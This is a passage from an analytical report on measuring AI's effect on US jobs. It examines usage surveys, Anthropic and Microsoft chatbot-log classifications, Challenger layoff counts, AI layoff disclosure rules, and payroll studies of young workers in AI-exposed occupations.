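Surveys of workers generally give higher figures than the Census Bureau's survey of firms, but their results also differ from each other. Goldschlag cites one by Hartley and co-authors in which the share of US workers using AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 36% a year later. In polls, Pew Research found a rise from 16% to 21% between 2024 and 2025, and Gallup found a rise from 12% to 19%. Wording may again explain part of the difference. Pew asked people how much of their work "is done with AI", with answers from "all" to "none". Someone who occasionally has a chatbot polish an email might well choose "not much" or "none", but would say yes if asked whether she ever uses AI at work.

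Workers report more AI use than firms do partly because employees often start using it on their own. In the Census data, workers used AI for work-related tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. A manager who answers for the firm may not know about a salesman's private chatbot account, or may not count it.

Neither kind of survey alone measures how much work AI does. An earlier paper by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that in late 2024, about 27% of US workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week, but the time they saved was equivalent to only 1.4% of all working hours.

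Later waves of the same national survey, with about 5,000 respondents each, covered individual tasks. Bick and colleagues showed respondents the ten most important tasks for their occupation in the O\*NET database and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one occupation in six, and no single task exceeded 70%. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than expected from their exposure scores, perhaps because of data-privacy rules or modest technical skills. Bick and colleagues also found that the overall share of workers using generative AI for their jobs has risen from 33% to 45%.

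These results matter for timing because people who do nearly the same work differ so much in whether they use AI. An occupation can reach 50% adoption because half its workers use AI for most of their tasks, or because all of them have started using it for half of their tasks, and the two cases could affect employment differently.

### How Anthropic labels a conversation

AI companies can study use from their records of what people typed, without relying on anyone's memory. The best-known analysis of such records is the Anthropic Economic Index, published by the company that makes the chatbot Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced its method, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a recent round.

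1. Anthropic sampled one million conversations from a week in February 2026. They came from Claude.ai, its chat website, and from its API, the interface through which developers build Claude into their own software.
2. An automated system matched each conversation to a task in O\*NET, and through the task to an occupation. It produced only aggregate results, so that the published data would not reveal individual transcripts.
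3. The system classified each conversation on Claude.ai as work, coursework or personal. Personal use made up 42% and coursework 12%.
4. It assigned each conversation to one of five patterns of interaction, which Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation.

Two of the five patterns count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over the whole task, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", the user asks for something and then asks for changes, such as having an email edited and then made more casual. In the other three patterns, which count as augmentation, the user works on something with Claude, asks it to check work, or learns from it. A feedback loop differs little from joint work on a draft, and a few words from the user could change how a conversation is classified.

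On Claude.ai, automation and augmentation are about equally common. Augmentation accounted for 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Automation is more common through the API, as one would expect when software sends the requests. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through the API followed an automation pattern.

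That share then fell sharply in the February 2026 data. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. Programmers were also moving to Claude Code, a coding tool that splits a job into many small API calls, each of which the system labels as a separate task. Because the tool's design changes the unit being counted, the trend partly reflects that design, and the fall doesn't necessarily mean that businesses had started giving work back to people.

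In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The same kind of work will therefore often look like augmentation in chat and like automation in Claude Code. For both products, the records don't show whether a paid writer would otherwise have written the piece.

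### Observed exposure and the gap between 94% and 33%

In March 2026 Anthropic combined its records of Claude use with exposure scores in a new measure called "observed exposure", described in *Labor market impacts*. Despite its name, the measure is closer to adoption than to exposure. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that a language model could speed up and if the records contain enough work-related use of Claude for it. Covered tasks receive full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if it is augmentation. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

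Suppose an office administrator spends 30% of her time on tasks where the recorded AI use is automation, 20% on tasks where it is augmentation, and 50% on tasks with little or no recorded use. Ignoring tasks that mix the two, her occupation's observed exposure is 0.30 + (0.5 × 0.20), or 40%, because augmentation is given half weight. If the system had labelled all the recorded use as augmentation, the score would be 25%, and if it had labelled it all as automation, 50%. The half weight is based on a judgement about which uses are more likely to affect jobs, which Anthropic did not measure.

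In the most widely quoted result, Eloundou and colleagues' beta score puts potential coverage in computer and mathematical occupations at 94%, whereas use of Claude covers 33%. Anthropic concludes that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capability". Some of the gap is feasible work for which people don't yet use AI. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal restrictions, missing software and the need for human checks may all hold back such use.

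But the gap has other causes too. Work done with ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini doesn't count, and neither does use of Claude that is too infrequent to reach the threshold. Assistive use gets half weight, so if people used Claude for every task in an occupation, but always as an assistant, observed exposure would be only 50%. The 94% is also uncertain because it depends on ratings from early 2023. The 61-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much work AI will take over once firms adopt it more widely.

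The same problem affects changes over time. If programmers stopped discussing their code with Claude and instead had it do the same tasks automatically, those tasks would count twice as much, even though AI had not reached any new ones. Anthropic reasonably considers such a move from chat to the API a sign that those jobs may soon change. But a reader who saw only the total could not tell this change apart from AI spreading to more of the job.

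Anthropic also compared its measure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, while beta alone showed no such relationship. This is modest support for Anthropic's measure, because its ranking partly agrees with the judgement of government analysts, but both could be wrong about future employment.

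### Microsoft's records and the missing job titles

Microsoft has done similar work with its own chatbot, Bing Copilot. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson and Jaffe (2025) used a language model to classify 200,000 anonymised conversations by the O\*NET work activities that the AI either assisted or performed. When a technician asks how to reset a router, for instance, the AI assists with the repair and performs the explaining. They use this distinction to predict which occupations are more likely to delegate tasks to AI and which to use it within existing ways of working.

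Their results look broader than Anthropic's. They found that AI could apply to most occupations, because most involve creating, processing or communicating information. In Anthropic's measure, computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, and 30% of workers have none. Differences between the two companies' users may partly explain this. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, though these occupations account for only about 4% of US employment.

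Bick and colleagues compared their survey with the Claude and Copilot data and similar data from ChatGPT. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 in how they distributed AI use across tasks. Bick and colleagues attribute much of this to the classifiers, which have the text of the conversation but usually not the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. A lawyer who has a chatbot tidy up a contract is drafting a legal document, but the classifier records her task as editing. Generic tasks such as editing dominate all the chat data, where the top ten tasks account for 46% to 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey.

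Managers made up 23% of the Claude users who responded to Anthropic's own survey, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, presumably because managers use Claude mostly for other things. This weakens any claim that a particular occupation is automating its work, because the records may show that people are automating programming tasks without showing that those people are programmers.

### What the labels leave out

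Any effect on employment begins after the conversation with Claude ends. A translator might have Claude translate a contract and use the afternoon she saves to take on another client. Alternatively, her client might have Claude translate the same contract and never commission her again. Both conversations are directive and count as automation, but only the second displaces anyone, and the person displaced is the translator, not the client using Claude.

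Augmentation can also reduce employment. A company might have ten copywriters who each produce twice as much because Claude helps them with every draft. If the company can sell only 40% more copy, it needs seven writers. It could reach that number without dismissing anyone, by not replacing three people who leave. Every conversation in its records would count as augmentation. If the company could sell 150% more copy, it would need to hire two or three more writers, even though the technology and the labels would be the same.

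In its June 2026 report, Anthropic gives some evidence for a more hopeful reading. It compared conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations with those about the worst-paid third. In the best-paid group, Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic argues that if people stay involved in the most valuable work, the pattern "looks more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing". That fairly describes the conversations, but it doesn't show how many people an employer needs, because one very involved user may be doing what three colleagues used to do.

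The same report linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their conversations. Those who used Claude in the most automated ways were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. This complicates using the automation share as a measure of threat. But the sample consisted of active Claude users, about 30% of them in computing and only 12% women. It would easily miss people who had lost work because someone else automated it. Enthusiasts may also be more willing to hand over whole tasks, although the result barely changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude.

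### What employers report

In its extra questions, the Census Bureau asked firms that used AI whether, in the past six months, AI had performed a task previously done by an employee, supplemented or enhanced an employee's task, or introduced a new task. Firms could choose more than one answer. In Goldschlag's summary, 44% of AI-using firms reported augmenting workers, 10% reported replacing tasks and 11% reported creating new ones. Of the firms that reported replacing tasks, 71% said they had replaced only "a small number".

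In a second, quite different set of percentages from the same survey, Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms used AI only to augment tasks and that 91% used it to augment tasks at all. The difference seems to come from the denominator, since according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, the 66% refers only to firms that reported some effect on workers' tasks. If the 91% has the same base, then the 44% of all AI users that augmented tasks make up 91% of that group, so about 48% of AI-using firms reported any effect on tasks. Firms that used AI only to augment tasks would then be about a third of AI users, not two-thirds, and roughly half of AI users would have reported no effect on tasks.

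The 10% of firms replacing tasks can be consistent with the Claude data, in which nearly half of chat conversations count as automation. A firm whose staff send Claude a thousand directive requests a month may reasonably answer that AI enhances its employees' work, since they are still there and responsible for it. The Census wording also requires that an employee previously did the task. A new company that uses AI for its bookkeeping from the first day has replaced nobody by this definition, even if it would otherwise have hired a bookkeeper.

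It is also risky to compare the 10% with the previous round of Census questions, from the winter of 2023–24, when about 27% of AI-using firms reported replacing workers' tasks, according to the 2024 paper quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Impact of AI on the economy*. Between the two rounds, the number of AI users grew, and the new wording added firms with lighter uses. Although replacement became rarer among AI users, on these rough figures it became more common among all firms, rising from roughly 1.2% (27% of the 4.6% or so that used AI in early 2024) to 1.8% (10% of the 18% that used it in the later round).

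In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. These reductions were more common among firms that used AI in more business functions or had invested more in operating it. After accounting for those two factors, the reductions had no significant link to how widely workers used AI for their own tasks. This gives some support to the distinction between AI that a firm builds into its operations and AI that employees use as an assistant. However, the evidence is a correlation in employers' own reports over six months, and firms that were already planning to cut staff may have been the most eager to invest in AI.

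## Counting the job cuts that employers attribute to AI

No US government agency counts jobs lost specifically to AI, so news reports usually quote figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month, the firm publishes the number of job cuts that US-based employers have announced, sorted by the reason each employer gave. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total.

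### From an announcement to a number

The firm counts corporate layoff announcements and, according to CME Group (2026), draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. It takes the employer's explanation as given. Employers first cited AI in 2023, so the series can't show whether earlier waves of automation produced similar announcements.

The firm seems to count each cut under a single reason. The ten reasons listed in Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) add up to 430,225 cuts for the first half of 2026, slightly less than the total of 443,604. If the firm counted some cuts under more than one reason, the sum would probably exceed the total. So when a company blames both weak sales and AI, the firm presumably assigns all of that company's cuts to one or the other.

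A cut enters the count when the employer announces it, which may be years before anyone leaves. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November 2026, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the firm's own release. That month Procter & Gamble said it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A range like that can't be converted into a single number of jobs; for a workforce of 40,000, it would mean 8,000 to 12,000. If enough people retire in the meantime, the company might not have to dismiss anyone.

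### The figures to November 2026

The firm's own *Challenger Report* (2025) gives 54,694 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives 142,393 for 2026, 2.6 times as many. That figure equals the sum of the 121,401 cuts through October in *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) and the 20,992 for November in *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), an article on a German finance site.

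AI's share of all announced cuts rose from 4.7% to 20.6%, faster than the number of cuts attributed to AI, because the total fell by 41%. The 2025 total included 314,729 cuts that employers attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's programme for shrinking the federal government, and to the loss of federal funding that followed. Without those cuts, AI's share in 2025 would have been 6.4%, and the share would have roughly tripled instead of more than quadrupling.

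The next table shows how much the count varied during 2026. Several rows are differences between cumulative totals, so they are correct only if the firm did not revise its figures for earlier months.

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
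| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's share of US job cuts rose from 7% in January 2026 to 26% in April, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026). The monthly counts also varied widely in 2025. Employers cited AI for 31,039 cuts in October, as Fortune (2025) reported, more than half of the cuts attributed to AI that year. They cited it for 6,280 in November and, judging by the annual total of 54,836, for only 142 in December.

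These swings make the count a poor basis for extrapolation. Projecting from the pace of the first five months of 2026 would have given about 193,000 cuts attributed to AI by the end of November, a third more than employers announced. Projecting from January and February alone would have given about 68,000, less than half the announced number.

The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI probably changed between May and November because the mix of employers changed, not because AI systems became far less capable and then recovered. A few large employers can dominate a month's count. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies citing AI in November included consumer products makers and insurers as well as technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month for all reasons, the most on record for their industry.

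### Crediting AI for other cuts

An employer may have reasons to blame AI for a layoff it would have made anyway. Telling investors that AI lets the company operate with fewer people sounds better than admitting that it hired too many or that sales are falling. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reports that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced a shift from footwear towards AI. Because the announcement concerned a change of business rather than a layoff, it shows only that investors sometimes reward a company for moving into AI.

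Most of the evidence that employers attribute too many job cuts to AI is expert opinion. In Outlook Business, Daniel Zhao points out that a company's stated reason may not be its real one, and Fabian Stephany suspects that firms are using AI "to make good excuses". Both remarks are plausible, but neither shows how many of the 142,393 cuts had another cause.

Other job cuts result from spending on AI rather than from AI taking over the work. Some technology companies say they are moving money from staff to AI investment. In April, Andy Challenger said that the money for certain roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. If a software company closes its events team to pay for data centres, it can honestly cite AI as the reason, even though no AI system has taken over the team's work.

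The firm's totals offer a rough check on whether employers have relabelled ordinary layoffs as AI cuts. Between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, cuts citing AI rose by 87,699, while cuts citing market and economic conditions fell by 89,448, from 245,086 to 155,638. The near match could reflect relabelling, but it could easily be a coincidence. Employers also announced fewer cuts for other reasons, such as restructuring, which fell from about 11,700 cuts a month in 2025 to 9,100 a month in the first half of 2026. National totals can't show whether any particular employer changed its explanation.

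Researchers could get better evidence by following the companies that cited AI to see whether it later did the tasks of the people who left, or whether the companies quietly hired replacements or sent the work abroad. The wording of an announcement may also help. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests that a plan that doesn't specify which work will be redesigned looks much like cost cutting. Challenger counts the job cuts in such a plan in full if the employer mentions AI.

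In the same article, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, says that labour data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. This is a fair objection to reading the count as a sign of mass unemployment, but it doesn't show that the announcements are false. The United States has roughly 160 million people in work, so 142,393 cuts are less than 0.1% of employment. National data might show no clear change even if every employer had told the truth.

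### Leaving AI out

Employers may also under-report job cuts caused by AI, because saying that software has replaced people can anger staff and customers, and "restructuring" is a safer word. *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), a post by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that companies have incentives to both over-report and under-report AI-driven layoffs.

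Employers could be reporting many AI-driven cuts under other headings. In the first half of 2026, they cited restructuring for 54,661 cuts and cost-cutting for 34,218. If AI caused all of these, the half-year's AI total would rise from 101,743 to 190,622, or from 23% of announced cuts to 43%. There is no reason to believe that AI caused all of them, but the published categories don't allow a tighter limit.

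State and federal laws known as WARN require larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. In 2025, New York's labour department began requiring employers to disclose on these notices whether the layoffs were related to AI. Giella reports that no employer filed a notice citing AI in the year after the change. Blumenfeld reports that New York employers still announced 19,756 job cuts in November 2025 and 5,334 in November 2026, although not every announced cut requires a notice.

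Giella offers two explanations: AI is not driving New York's layoffs, or employers are not reporting the cause accurately. What employers report may also depend on the audience. A chief executive who tells investors about savings from AI is promoting the company, while the person who fills in a state form has little to gain from mentioning AI and may worry about the legal consequences. Some employers may also not know what counts as an AI-driven layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

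The zero is therefore weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs in New York. It more strongly suggests that the reason employers give for layoffs depends on who is asking. The same doubt applies to the national count, where employers probably have more incentive to mention AI.

Counts of announced cuts can also miss layoffs at small employers, which can dismiss people without announcing anything. The official displaced worker survey implies that about 2.5 million people a year were displaced between 2023 and 2025. Challenger counted 1.17 million announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, a total raised by federal layoffs. The two sources define job loss differently, but the gap between them suggests that many layoffs are missing from the announcement count.

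### Losses outside the announcement

Even if every employer were candid about every layoff, the total would still leave out unfilled posts and jobs never created. These accounted for most of the loss in the earlier example of a firm with 100 support staff.

Jobs can also be lost at a company other than the one that uses AI. A bank might replace its outside call centre with an AI system and dismiss none of its own staff. If the call-centre company then laid off 200 people because it had lost its largest customer, it would truthfully give the lost contract as the reason. Challenger has a separate heading for cuts attributed to lost contracts, which totalled 38,755 in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't show how many of the lost customers had switched to AI.

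Competition has a similar effect. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of an early adopter of AI that outcompetes a rival and forces it to downsize. The rival might cite falling demand or bankruptcy, which together accounted for 17,677 cuts in the first half of 2026. The rival may never have used AI, so even a careful investigation of that company alone would not trace the cuts to AI.

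These missing losses all make the count too low, but it is also a gross figure, so it leaves out jobs gained. Challenger publishes employers' hiring plans, which came to 678,188 jobs in the first eleven months of 2026, almost as many as the 692,510 announced cuts. Subtracting the planned hires from the cuts would not give net displacement, however. According to *US-Arbeitsmarkt*, about 72% of the planned hires were for seasonal jobs, such as holiday work in warehouses, and the total is not limited to jobs that AI created.

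### What disclosure rules make employers count

Legislators have tried to get better information by requiring employers to report it. The rules and bills differ in what triggers a report, and so in which of these job losses they could reveal.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What employers report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | In force since 2025 | Whether a layoff is related to AI |
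| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether a workforce reduction is connected to AI or other technological change |
| California's SB 951 | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 | Mass layoffs, relocations or terminations for which AI is responsible |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature, signature unconfirmed | AI's effects on hiring and business practices, once a year |
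| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill before Congress | Layoffs, hires, retraining and unfilled vacancies because of AI, each quarter |

The New York, Connecticut and California rules in the first three rows all rely on layoff notices, so an employer that lays off too few people to require a notice doesn't have to disclose anything. The invented firm's five layoffs would probably be too few, and its ten unfilled posts certainly wouldn't require a notice. At best, these rules can record the cause of large, sudden cuts.

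They would also produce different totals from the same events. Connecticut's question covers other technological changes, so a warehouse that installs new conveyor belts could answer yes without using any AI, while a New York warehouse in the same position should answer no. California's labour agency will have to publish a quarterly statewide summary of "technological displacements", which may help track California over time but would be hard to add to New York's figures. California will also study AI's effect on hiring separately, which could cover some of what its notices leave out.

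New York's AI Labor Information Act would go further by requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). An employer that stopped hiring junior staff would have to report even if it had laid nobody off. Smaller businesses would be exempt, including many of the new companies that use AI from their first day.

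Both houses of the legislature passed the Act in June 2026. In late August its sponsors and labour leaders called on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026), and lawmakers were still pressing her in early September. She must act by the end of the year on employment bills that reach her, according to National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Re-Elected* (2026). For New York, Giella's 3 December review of state rules mentions only the layoff notices, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Act had not yet become law.

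The federal bill from Senators Hawley and Warner has the widest coverage of the five. Three members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. Companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Including hires and unfilled vacancies would bring the figures closer to a net count within each employer. The figures could still miss job cuts at the call-centre company that lost its contract, since it may not know that its customer switched to AI.

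### "Due in whole or in part"

All these rules require the employer to decide whether AI caused job cuts. The familiar legal wording "due in whole or in part" does not specify whether the layoff as a whole or each lost job must be due to AI, even though it sounds broad enough to prevent evasion.

Suppose two identical insurers each employ 300 claims handlers. Over a year, each loses customers, so its claims fall by a fifth. Each also buys AI software that reduces the staff time per claim by a sixth. Each now needs 300 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 200 handlers and dismisses 100.

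The first insurer treats the layoff as a single decision. The software was one of the managers' reasons for it, so the insurer counts the layoff as partly due to AI and reports 100 job cuts.

The second insurer considers each post separately. With the software but no fall in claims, it would have needed 250 handlers, so AI alone would have eliminated 50 posts. With the fall in claims but no software, it would have needed 240, so lost business alone would have eliminated 60. These add up to 110, although only 100 posts disappeared, because both figures include 10 posts that either cause alone would have eliminated. The second insurer counts AI as at least part of the cause for those 10 and for the 40 that would have survived without the software, so it reports 50.

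Both insurers have followed the rule honestly. A stricter rule covering only layoffs due entirely to AI, like the one in an early draft of California's law, would not remove the difference.

| What the employer assesses | "In whole or in part" | "Entirely" |
|---|---|---|
| The layoff as one event | 100 | 0 |
| Each post separately | 50 | 40 |

The words "in part" also set no minimum for AI's contribution. If the software saved only 1% of the time on each claim, each insurer would need about 238 handlers and would dismiss 62, compared with 60 without the software. An insurer that treats the layoff as one event would report all 62, even though AI accounted for only two of them.

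A regulator could remove some of the ambiguity by stating whether the phrase applies to a layoff or to a post, and how large AI's contribution must be. It could also require employers to report facts they can document, such as which tasks AI now does and how many hours staff used to spend on them. The second insurer's calculation would still depend on how many handlers it would have needed without the software, which a real employer would have to estimate.

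## Estimating the effect on employment

Economists who study a whole country also need to estimate what employment would have been without AI. They usually rank occupations by exposure score, compare how employment changed in the more and less exposed ones after AI spread, and treat the less exposed ones as the counterfactual.

### How the comparison works

Suppose that more exposed and less exposed occupations each employed 100 people in 2022. By 2026, the more exposed ones employ 94 and the less exposed ones 110. If all these occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI, the more exposed ones should also employ 110, so they are 16 people short. The relative gap is

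gap = 1 − (*E*₁ ÷ *E*₀) ÷ (*L*₁ ÷ *L*₀)

where *E* is employment in the more exposed occupations, *L* is employment in the less exposed ones, and 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period. In this case, the gap is 1 − 0.94 ÷ 1.10, or about 14.5%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposed employment | 94 ÷ 100 − 1 | −6% |
| Difference in growth rates | −6 − 10 | −16 percentage points |
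| Relative gap | 94 ÷ 110 − 1 | −14.5% |
| Change in total employment | 204 ÷ 200 − 1 | +2% |

Employment in exposed occupations fell by 6%. The rest of the 14.5% gap between exposed and other occupations comes from growth in the others, so it would be wrong to report that exposed employment fell by 14.5%.

The gap measures AI's effect only if two assumptions hold. The first is that, without AI, employment in the more exposed occupations would have grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Researchers can check whether the two groups grew at the same rate in earlier years, but this doesn't prove they would have continued to. The second is that AI didn't affect employment in the less exposed occupations. Suppose 5 of the 110 people in those occupations took their jobs only because they couldn't find work in the more exposed ones. Without AI, the less exposed group would have grown to 105.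 The true shortfall in the more exposed occupations would then be 11 people out of 105, or 10.5%, and the method would overstate it.

Researchers usually run a regression, which lets them add controls. Controlling for remote work, for example, means comparing occupations that are similarly suited to working from home but differ in exposure to AI.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025. The latest version uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms present in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' beta score, using the GPT-4 ratings, and workers into six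 age groups.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. This is evidence against a general fall in demand for those occupations' work, which should have affected experienced staff too. It is weaker evidence against explanations that involve hiring, such as a recruitment freeze, which mostly affects people who don't yet have a job.

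Reduced hiring seems to account for the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they were absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from one. Young workers' separation rates dropped after 2022, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, but hiring rates diverged between the two groups. If AI is responsible, counts of layoffs miss most of this displacement.

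The estimated effect also depends on how AI is used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to score occupations by how much of the use was automation or augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with an automation score one standard deviation higher. Augmentation had no clear relationship with employment for these workers and a small positive one for workers over 40. Base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs, although the data exclude bonuses and pay in shares.

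The study found no widespread displacement for all ages combined. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

### From 13% to 19%

Successive versions of the study had headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19%, but the three were not all calculated the same way. The first two, based on data to July and September 2025, came from regressions that controlled for shocks to each firm. The 19% is the simple gap, with no controls. The simple gap in July 2025 was 15%, so it widened by 4 percentage points in eleven months, rather than the 6 implied by comparing 13% with 19%.

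The firm-level control compares young employees in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same firm in the same month. If a bank freezes hiring because lending has fallen, and the freeze affects its young analysts and young cashiers equally, the estimate doesn't change. But if the bank stops hiring analysts for a reason unrelated to AI, the control doesn't remove that effect from the estimate.

These controlled estimates are sensitive to how the data are prepared and which firms are included. For the 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in occupation codes that had been missing for about 30% of the sample. When they applied the August 2025 rules for selecting firms to the new data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (for small changes, a log point is close to one percent)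 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth changed little, from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. Looser selection rules gave significant declines for both groups. The results still suggest a decline within firms.

### The Yale Budget Lab and the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, asks whether the whole labour market is changing unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which describes the lab's October 2025 report, explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. The lab used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate.

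It measures change in the mix of occupations with a dissimilarity index:

*D* = ½ × Σ |*s*ᵢ,₁ − *s*ᵢ,₀|

Here *s*ᵢ is occupation *i*'s share of total employment, and the sum runs over all occupations. Halving the sum avoids counting each shift twice, once in the occupation that lost share and once in the one that gained it. The result is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. In the invented case, the exposed occupations' share falls from 50% to 46.1% and the others' rises from 50% to 53.9%, so *D* is 3.9 percentage points.

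The index does not show which occupations lost workers or whether total employment fell. It would also be 3.9 points if the less exposed occupations had shrunk instead, and zero if every occupation had lost a tenth of its workers. The lab therefore made two other checks. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived*, it found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, and that exposure among unemployed people was not rising.

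The occupational mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the difference was small and "predates the widespread introduction of AI in the workforce", according to the Yale Budget Lab study quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The lab's comparison periods included the years when computers and the internet spread. *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (2026), a Russian news article about the research, reports the lab's caution that the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release were a short time to judge a large technological change, and that overall stability doesn't rule out effects on particular occupations, firms or groups.

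The lab published another analysis on 14 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the analysis found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the occupational mix still had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

### When the decline began

AI chatbots can't explain a decline that began before employers had them. Two papers from January 2026 found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford. One is *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated Before ChatGPT*, by Morgan Frank and colleagues. In the other, Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the Stanford economists' diagnosis "flawed".

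Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the two groups of occupations were already diverging, because their data show it. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment held up much better in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, probably because office work was better protected. By mid-2020, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. They had lost that gain by November 2022, and by mid-2026 they were about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position, a total fall of about 30 points.

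The starting date therefore depends partly on the baseline. If the decline is measured from the mid-2020 peak, it began more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and over 40% of it came before the release. It came after the release if the baseline is the pre-pandemic level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped in late 2022. This is a good argument that the pandemic boom isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out another cause that took effect in 2022.

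An immediate fall after November 2022 would also be hard to attribute to AI, since early chatbots could do little and few firms used them. In a February 2026 reply to their critics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls and found no notable decline in entry-level employment until 2024, SIEPR reports. AI is a more plausible cause from then on, because the models had improved and more firms were using them. But the later start suggests that the simple gap, which starts in November 2022, includes some decline that AI didn't cause.

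### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Iscenko and Millet argue that this hurt young workers most. In a slowdown, firms stop hiring and fewer employees resign, so even without AI there are fewer openings for people looking for their first job.

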